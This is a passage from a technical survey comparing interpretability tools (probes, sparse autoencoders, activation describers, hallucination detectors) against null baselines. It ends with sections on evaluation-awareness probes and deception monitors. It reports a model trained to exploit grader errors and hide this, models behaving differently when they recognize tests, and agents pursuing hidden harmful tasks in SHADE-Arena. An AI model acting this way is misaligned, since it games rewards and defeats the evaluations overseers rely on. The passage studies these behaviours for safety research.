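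On ELMo's word vectors, a probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, but the real tags needed a shorter message, at 173 kilobits compared with 302. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, while the message was shorter for the real tags for all ten. Message length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another tagging test, a probe scored 97.8% on the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% on that of an untrained one, but the untrained network needed a message about 50% longer.

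The method can give misleading results. A second way of computing the message length, which directly includes the size of the probe, usually agreed with the first. But on judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, it produced a slightly shorter message for the second layer of the random network than for that of the trained one.

### What probing studies use now

Some recent work still follows the 2019 method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for instance, gives each distinct word a random part of speech. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard baseline for probes, but describes the control more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs. The difference matters because if every example gets its own random label, nothing a probe memorizes in training helps on new examples, so even a very powerful probe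 should score at chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used shuffled labels as a control for probes that sort the evidence given to a model into three classes. Across 13 models, the probes scored 69% to 91% with real labels and averaged 33% with shuffled ones. This control rules out some procedural errors, such as test answers leaking into training, but doesn't measure how much the probes relied on memorized words.

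Random labels can also set the baseline too low. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for the answers to 191 four-way questions and gave each question a uniformly random control label. The real answer was "A" for 71 of the questions, so a probe that always chose "A" would score 37% on the real labels and about 25% on the control labels, a selectivity of 12 points. A selectivity of 12 would therefore not have shown that the activations held information about the answer. The probes at the position of interest stayed under 10, which supports the paper's conclusion that the activations there held none.

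Better controls preserve whatever the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicts success from activations taken at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well by identifying the position alone. One control shuffles labels only among activations from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate. The real probes' AUC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between examples for the same reason. On one of its tasks, the control scored 24%, exactly the score expected from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

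*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether video models represent having seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Its null model is a probe given only the clip's brightness, contrast and motion instead of the model's activations. This probe reached an AUC of 0.58 to 0.66, so comparing the models with chance (0.5) would have overstated their results. The weakest model still beat its own baseline by 0.16.

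*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses random directions in the activations as its null. These scored about 0.5, while the trained probes scored 0.7 or more, so an arbitrary direction does not match the probes' performance. However, the test and deployment examples came from different datasets, so the trained direction could be picking up a difference in topic or style. A classifier given only the text would help check this, particularly where probes serve as monitors.

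### Distance still affects grammar probes

Newer grammar probes are still biased toward linking nearby words. A *structural probe* transforms a model's activations so that words close together in the sentence's syntax tree end up close together in space, then links the nearest words into a tree. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT. The probes were far more accurate than a baseline based on word distance, but in simple sentences their accuracy fell by 40 points when the subject was three words from its verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", a related probe tended to link "moves" to "cat" as well as to its subject, "mouse". Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which may explain the bias.

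Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, scored a structural probe for BERT separately on 42 relations. Three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between its words, the spread of those distances, and how varied the parent words are. These properties predict which relations are easy, but not which words belong together, so the result doesn't show that a rule using only them could parse as well as the probe. As a control, they repeated the analysis on a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, and the findings did not hold. Such a model is a more exact null than an untrained network because it has learned which words occur together and lacks only information about their order.

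## Sparse autoencoders compared with random dictionaries

A probe can find only properties for which someone has labeled examples, but a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it to rewrite each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction will correspond to one concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. On some of these measures, SAEs can score almost as well when the language model has random weights or when parts of the SAE are random.

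### How an SAE works and how researchers score it

An activation in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, is a list of 2,304 numbers. SAE researchers assume that the model represents far more concepts than that, as overlapping directions of which only a few are active at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions in two steps:

- encoder: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

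Here x is the activation and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The encoder computes z, a list of perhaps 73,728 numbers called latents, and the function f sets all but a few (say 160) to zero, so the encoder determines when a latent is active. The decoder determines what an active latent contributes to x̂. It has one direction for each latent, multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value, and adds up the results. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active latents small.

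Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected the usual tests into a standard suite. Four measures matter most here:

- *Reconstruction* is usually reported as explained variance, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. This is already a skill score, with zero set at a null model that always returns the average activation.
- *Automated interpretability* uses a language model to describe a latent from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.
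- *Sparse probing* picks the one or five latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a labeled concept, then trains a probe on those latents alone.
- *Causal editing* changes one fact in the model's answers and checks that related facts stay the same. The test comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*. For example, an experimenter copies some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French. The score is the average of two shares, the target answers that changed correctly and the other answers that stayed the same.

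Very simple baselines score high on some of these measures. An edit that does nothing changes no target answers and preserves nearly all the others, so it scores about 0.5 on causal editing. SAEBench's interpretability test uses 14 texts per latent, 10 of them random, so always answering "no" is right 71% of the time if none of the random texts activates the latent. For sparse probing, Karvonen and colleagues used the raw values in Gemma's activations instead of latents and scored 0.65.

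### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model, as Adebayo and colleagues had done with image classifiers to test heatmaps. They used models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors through which the model receives each token (a word or piece of a word). A third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every embedding, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

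They trained a separate SAE on each version, using 100 million tokens, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described the latents. Given texts with some tokens highlighted, it then predicted whether those tokens activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the AUCs for the random and trained versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. Interpretability scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores separated the two in one-layer transformers.

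A random network can produce interpretable latents because it still responds to each word in a consistent way. If an activation is a sum of a few word-related directions, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse z but different directions. An SAE can then find a latent for a single word, and a language model can describe it correctly. The probes on untrained networks in the previous section also benefited from this consistency. The interpretability score is accurate for such latents, but it reflects the structure of the text rather than anything the network learned. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input sparser, but they left open whether this matters more than preserving the sparsity already there.

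A different measure, token entropy, did separate trained from random models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated it most and computed the entropy of its activity over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. Entropy was also high for the noise control, whose latents nobody could describe, so high entropy is evidence of abstract concepts only for latents that also have a good description.

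### A test with known features

Randomizing the language model shows what a score owes to the model's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the SAE's own training instead. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. To see whether an SAE had found a feature, they looked for a decoder direction with a cosine of more than 0.8 to it. (The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

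When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the best designs on real models, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

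Feature frequencies explain much of the gap between 71% and 7–9%. In the test's distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity. An SAE can therefore explain a lot of the variance without learning the rare features, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

### Three partly frozen SAEs

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts:

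- In the *frozen decoder*, every direction stays at its random starting point while the encoder learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, random weights determine what each latent responds to. The SAE learns only the decoder and the thresholds for activation.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, directions can move, but their cosine with the starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs:

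| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On the interpretability test, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 (0.88 in the body of the paper) and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper concludes that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing these scores along with baseline and SAE scores of 0.69 and 0.72 for probing and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every test.

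The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some measures. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. At the higher settings for the number of active latents, the frozen decoder's editing score ranged from 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so the difference is larger than it looks. In the table, the lift over doing nothing is 0.22 for the trained SAE, 0.14 for the frozen encoder and 0.05 for the frozen decoder.

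Probing with one latent also shows the smallest gap. With five latents, the trained SAE's skill score against the frozen decoder rises from 0.09 to 0.26. The gap is wider elsewhere too. These are the BatchTopK scores in two other places, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta:

| | Gemma, probing (one latent) | Gemma, editing | Llama, probing (one latent) | Llama, editing |
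|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.806 | 0.512 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.730 | 0.493 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.722 | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The editing scores here are almost useless for judging the baselines, since even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that does nothing. One frozen SAE of another design failed completely on Llama, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.500 on probing, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing. Edits probably do so little because these layers come too late in the model. Karvonen and colleagues note that, in a spelling task, the model has by then moved the relevant information away from the original word, so changing that word's activation has little effect.

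Across all three places and both SAE designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. "Match" is therefore too strong for the frozen decoder and frozen encoder. It fits the soft-frozen decoder better, but that baseline has a separate problem.

### How much a soft-frozen SAE can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is a true null model, because the chance that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. This is correct if "within reach" means that a direction can line up exactly with the feature, but a direction can still move most of the way toward it.

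Let s be the starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. The rule allows the SAE to learn 0.8s + 0.6u, which has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with s. If a feature is perpendicular to s, training can set u equal to that feature, which gives the learned direction a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2,304, or 0.02, so the soft-frozen decoder can reach a cosine about 29 times larger than chance. That is below the 0.8 standard of the synthetic test, but the decoder can still hold a great deal of learned information.

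Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits. Adding their fully frozen decoder, with the same kind of random start, completes the series:

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
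| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The bottom row suggests that editing scores depend on learned directions. Letting each direction turn by at most 18 degrees raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, most of the way to the trained SAE's score. Korznikov and colleagues take the small decline in score as the minimum cosine rises from 0.80 to 0.95 as a sign that editing scores don't depend on learned directions. The soft-frozen decoder is better understood as a partly trained SAE than as a random one. Ordinary SAEs go through a similar stage. After 10% of training, one SAE's directions mostly had a cosine near 0.8 with their starting points, and it already explained 82% of the variance, against 86% at the end. Korznikov and colleagues infer that SAEs may score well without discovering new directions,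 but the same observation is consistent with a small turn in a 2,304-dimensional space being enough to learn something useful.

Probing scores hardly change in the table, and there is a simple reason. Sparse probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from the encoder, and the encoder was free to learn in every row. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE from Google's Gemma Scope collection, so that every latent had the wrong direction. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, then built a fully random SAE with the same average number of active latents:

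| | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores. Freezing the decoder can therefore affect these scores only through what the encoder learns when trained with it, so a good score on either measure is weak evidence that random SAEs are as good as trained ones.

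The fully random SAE is the strictest null model, and the trained SAE beat it on every measure. The random SAE's results also show that some raw scores mean little on their own. Chanin points out that its probing score of 0.744 could be mistaken for that of a weak but working SAE. The trained SAE's skill score against it is 0.45. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering "no". For editing, the random SAE is too easy to beat, because its poor reconstructions damage the model's answers and it scores well below an edit that does nothing. Against the edit that does nothing, the trained SAE has a skill score of about 0.39.

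### Why a large dictionary matches some concepts by chance

Sparse probing searches the whole dictionary for the latent that best separates a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will separate the concept by chance. Htut and colleagues ruled out a similar explanation for attention heads, but they chose from 384 heads, whereas an SAE may have 73,728 latents.

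The size of the dictionary is only part of the explanation. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature, which is four times the typical 0.02 for a single random direction but still small. Chance matches get much closer if activations vary mainly along a few directions. For example, if a concept and all the random directions lay within the same 50 dimensions, the best cosine would be above 0.5. The results for frozen decoders fit this account. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions to match the spread of Gemma's activations instead of uniformly, the score for probing with one latent rose from 0.669 to 0.692 and explained variance rose from 0.430 to 0.570.

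A lucky match is still a real correlation, since the probe has to work on new texts, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder learned the concept through training. Causal editing also involves a search, because SAEBench trains a mask on 7,000 examples to choose which latents to copy. Part of the score therefore comes from the mask's training. A method that also learns its directions from such examples scores 0.87.

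### Prompts and linear classifiers

That method is a competitor to SAEs, not a null model. Much simpler competitors have also beaten SAEs. *AxBench* (2025) tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers bring in a chosen concept. According to Chanin's summary, SAEs did worse than both prompting and difference-in-means. Prompting means asking the model to include the concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it and uses the result as the steering direction.

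For probing, Chanin cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which ordinary logistic regression outperformed probes built on SAE latents. It did better even when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. Also that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on a safety-related task and gave SAE research a lower priority.

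These defeats and the frozen baselines support different conclusions. When an SAE loses to logistic regression, someone who already has labeled examples has little reason to use it for that job, but the result doesn't show that the SAE's latents are arbitrary. Defenders can reply that SAEs are meant to find concepts nobody thought to label, which neither a prompt nor a classifier can do. That is a fair point, but SAEs then need a benchmark for discovery, which probing or steering toward a concept chosen in advance doesn't provide.

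*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) responds to *AxBench* more directly. It used a supervised procedure to select and label an SAE's latents, and steering with those latents performed nearly as well as LoRA, a parameter-efficient form of fine-tuning. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from choosing the wrong latents. However, because the selection needs supervision, the method loses the SAE's main advantage of being unsupervised. Chance matches are also a concern again, and running a random dictionary through the same selection procedure would be the natural control.

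### Newer benchmarks with known features

A benchmark with known features can test discovery, at least on artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. It is more realistic than the test with 3,200 random directions because some features occur together and others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting the features its latents matched, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.974. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected.) Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction, so the SAEs' failures there must come from their training. On real models, some failures might instead arise because concepts are not single directions.

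Both artificial tests show that a design can reconstruct its input well and still learn poor features. In SynthSAEBench, the design with the best reconstruction was poor at recovering features. The results differ on which design is best. When Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK was the best at recovering features and Matryoshka was the worst. The teams used different training settings and averaged their scores differently, so the ranking may depend on those choices as much as on the designs.

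Researchers who know the true features can also test the measures themselves, by building a perfect SAE from those features and scoring it. Chanin did this for spurious correlation removal, a SAEBench measure of how well deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better, with scores that generally rose with the SAE's true quality. But when it used 16 latents to detect single features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99, even though their directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79 with the true features.

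## Tools that read activations compared with tools that read only the text

Someone has to work out what each latent of a sparse autoencoder means, but newer tools translate activations directly into sentences. Others use activations to detect when a model is making something up, lying or recognizing a test. These tools are all based on the claim that a model's activations reveal something its visible text does not. The matching null model is a predictor that gets only the text and, ideally, has the same general knowledge and training as the tool. Cruder null models get only the text's length or format.

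### Describing activations without seeing them

An activation describer is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and answers questions about them in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two kinds. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an ordinary model, with no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) fine-tunes a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole text. Their test, also used in earlier papers on both methods, covered six kinds of facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the target's input. As a null model, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question.

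| Share of correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither describer beat the null model on average. Any language model can state that the United States uses the dollar, so a describer only has to recover the words "United States" from the activations. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To check whether it could explain the scores, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The average was again 0.64. LIT may work differently, but its score is no evidence that it does more than text inversion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns the same reconstruct-then-answer procedure into a method.

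A better test needs facts that the target knows but that neither the text nor the describer contains. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country and a favorite food, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The describer then had to name the attributes from activations on new text about these people. In one version of the dataset, called PersonaQA, the attributes fit the person's name, so a describer could guess them from stereotypes. A second version shuffled the attributes among people, and a third used made-up ones. These are the average accuracies over the six attributes for Llama:

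| | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT leads in the top row partly because the text-only model was wordier and an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens. Shuffling removed most of the lead. Patchscopes kept some accuracy, mainly on sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and the method makes one attempt per layer.

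The zeros could mean that the describers can't read the facts, or that the activations don't hold them in a readable form. Li and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with a reverse experiment, in which they trained the describers on facts about the made-up people but did not train the target on them. A faithful describer would have found nothing, but the two describers used their own knowledge to name the made-up attributes with accuracies of 12% to 50%.

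### Trained describers and text inversion

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers, called oracles, on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks. On the paper's own version of the shuffled dataset, the oracles scored about 14% for three open models, while untrained copies given the same activations scored about 5%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference. Training also teaches an oracle to give short, plausible guesses, so the closest null model would be the trained oracle given the activations for a different person.

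The oracles also outperformed earlier interpretability methods on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method. A simple alternative that needs no activations is to have the model complete a user's message that begins "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best activation-free method on two of three kinds of secret.

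However, the activations of fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves strong traces in a model's activations that simple tools can detect even on random text. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit these traces by using secret-word models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.

In about 600,000 of their million training examples, the oracles had to produce words near a given position, which trained them in text inversion. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) therefore tested an oracle on cases where the text was the same but the model's situation differed. The paper used pairs of problems, one complete and one missing necessary information, and 54 passages of reasoning that could occur word for word in both. The oracle classified the two versions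 identically in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing information.

They also ran the exact null model, an oracle with no activations. They asked it about topics that Chinese language models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training seems to have weakened its own censorship. An investigator who saw only the answers given with activations might have attributed them to the target model's hidden knowledge.

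Other tests favor tools that read activations. When Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the text hardly changed. A language model that read the text didn't detect the shift, but the oracle did. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) put the same text through three fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a different secret word, and the describer gave three different answers. Text inversion can't explain the different answers, though traces of the fine-tuning may have made the words easier to find.

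Some poor results also came from how researchers used the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tested oracles on explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received one activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50, which beat the same model reading the full text. On a task about whether a model was flattering the user, the oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it nearly always answered "no", yet its AUC was 0.83. An oracle can therefore rank cases usefully even when its accuracy is no better than that of a constant answer.

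### Stronger and weaker readers of the text

A newer kind of tool for describing activations needs no questions or labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They expect an ordinary language model given the full input would score high on all their numerical tests, so they use those tests only to compare such tools with each other.

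Their auditing experiment is a better test of usefulness. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in an automated grader and to hide that it did so. Agents with the describer could identify the cause of this behavior without seeing any training data, and did so more often than agents with other tools. But the describer started as a copy of the investigated model, so it may have already contained the information it reported. This weakens the evidence that the describer got the information from the activations, though it matters little to an auditor, since the information came from the investigated model either way.

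How well descriptions of activations compare with the text also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either input.

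The comparison with Qwen suggests that its activations hold information missing from its answers. But the describer had extra training, so a text reader with similar training would be a closer null. An auditor who can give the text to Opus gains little from the descriptions on these tasks. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study in which several activation-based methods, including this kind of describer, were no better than a transcript reader at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

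### Hallucination detectors and answer length

A hallucination detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be false. Some detectors use activations, such as EigenScore, which has a model answer the same question several times and measures how consistent the activations are. Perplexity instead uses the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer, and semantic entropy measures how much several answers differ in meaning. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested six detectors on about 11,600 questions, with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

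Many earlier studies took their gold labels from ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference answer, and counted any score below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris", the one shared word makes up all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. ROUGE-L combines these shares into 2/7, or about 0.29, so this correct answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, the same happens to every answer of six words or more.

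Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that a language model acting as judge labeled as wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on typical answers. Changing the labels changed the detectors' AUC considerably, as these results for Mistral on questions from Google searches show:

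| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (uses activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore (uses activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth of the six detectors to first. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that is relative to the lower score, and the drop from the original score is 31%. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrank by 76%, from 0.352 to 0.084. Llama's results changed less, and some of its detectors did better with the judge's labels.

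The scores of the detectors that ROUGE-L favored most correlate strongly with answer length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80. Because ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores, these detectors could agree with its labels by tracking length rather than truth. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the AUC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964, although it added no new information.

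Length also predicts the judge's labels, because incorrect answers tend to be longer. A small example shows how far this alone can take a detector. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose a detector uses only the length of an answer and rates longer answers as more likely to be wrong. Of 100 correct answers, 50 are short, 30 are medium and 20 are long. Of 100 incorrect answers, 20 are short, 30 are medium and 50 are long. A random incorrect answer is longer than a random correct one with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.55, and the two tie with probability 0.29. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.55 + 0.145, or about 0.70. If an automatic label counts every long answer as incorrect, the 20 long correct answers are mislabeled and the AUC rises to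 0.84, although neither the answers nor the detector changed. Comparing only answers of equal length would bring the AUC down to 0.5.

The real length baselines did about as well as the one in the example. These are the average AUCs over three question sets, with the judge's labels and five sample answers in the prompt:

| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
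| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in their length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Both detectors that use activations scored below a length baseline on both models. EigenScore's deficit on Llama was only 0.004, and it depends on choosing the better of the two length measures after seeing the results. Semantic entropy scored above the better length measure on both models, but only by about 0.02. Comparing it with 0.5 instead would make its advantage look more than ten times as large.

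### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that a prompt comes from a test rather than from someone who wants help. Safety evaluations would be misleading if a model behaved better when it recognized a test, so researchers train probes to detect this recognition in activations. They usually train the probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The two also differ in format, since many benchmark questions are multiple-choice.

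Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose. A language model rewrote real user requests as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of conversations from a dialogue benchmark served as casual test prompts. The main training sets had matching lengths. The table shows the percentage of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests:

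| Training data | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chat | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

A trivial rule that calls every prompt in benchmark format a test would be right on two of the four groups, and the standard probe averages 51%. This result shows that the probe can't distinguish "this is a test" from "this looks like a benchmark". The model may still have evaluation awareness, since it might reasonably infer from a multiple-choice format that someone is testing it.

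The probe in the bottom row averages 98%, but it is premature to conclude, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) does, that it recovers a genuine signal of context. The probe classified all of the everyday conversation prompts as tests, even though the opening line of such a conversation gives little sign that anyone is testing the model. The probe may have learned to tell the source datasets apart, which could be checked with a classifier that reads only the text.

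*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested a classifier that used only word counts on 400 prompts that several studies had used for scoring. The classifier separated test prompts from real requests with an AUC of 0.993, while prompt length alone reached 0.595. This shows that a probe could score well on these prompts by responding to format. It doesn't show that text classifiers outperform activation probes in general, because the word-count classifier had learned from labeled examples in this set and the published probes had not.

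Those studies reported each model's best layer, the one where AUC lay farthest from 0.5, so even a meaningless direction would appear somewhat predictive. Noël built meaningless directions by randomly flipping the labels within the training pairs of one study. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for four models, each tested with two prompt formats. The published score clearly exceeded the null in only three of the eight cases.

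The wording of the training prompts mattered too. Noël tried 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks, and the correlation between a model's score and its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range. These correlations are unstable because each covers only four models, but the sign also depended on the wording in two other model families.

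Better training prompts solve only part of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which makes the probe's direction less likely to reflect format. But the paper tested the probe on datasets that were not matched in this way.

### Deception probes against monitors that read text

Probes for lying and sabotage also need a text-only baseline, because a language model can often detect both by reading what an agent writes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes trained to detect falsehoods with a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 and with the agents' own reports. One test was SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents try to complete a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned work.

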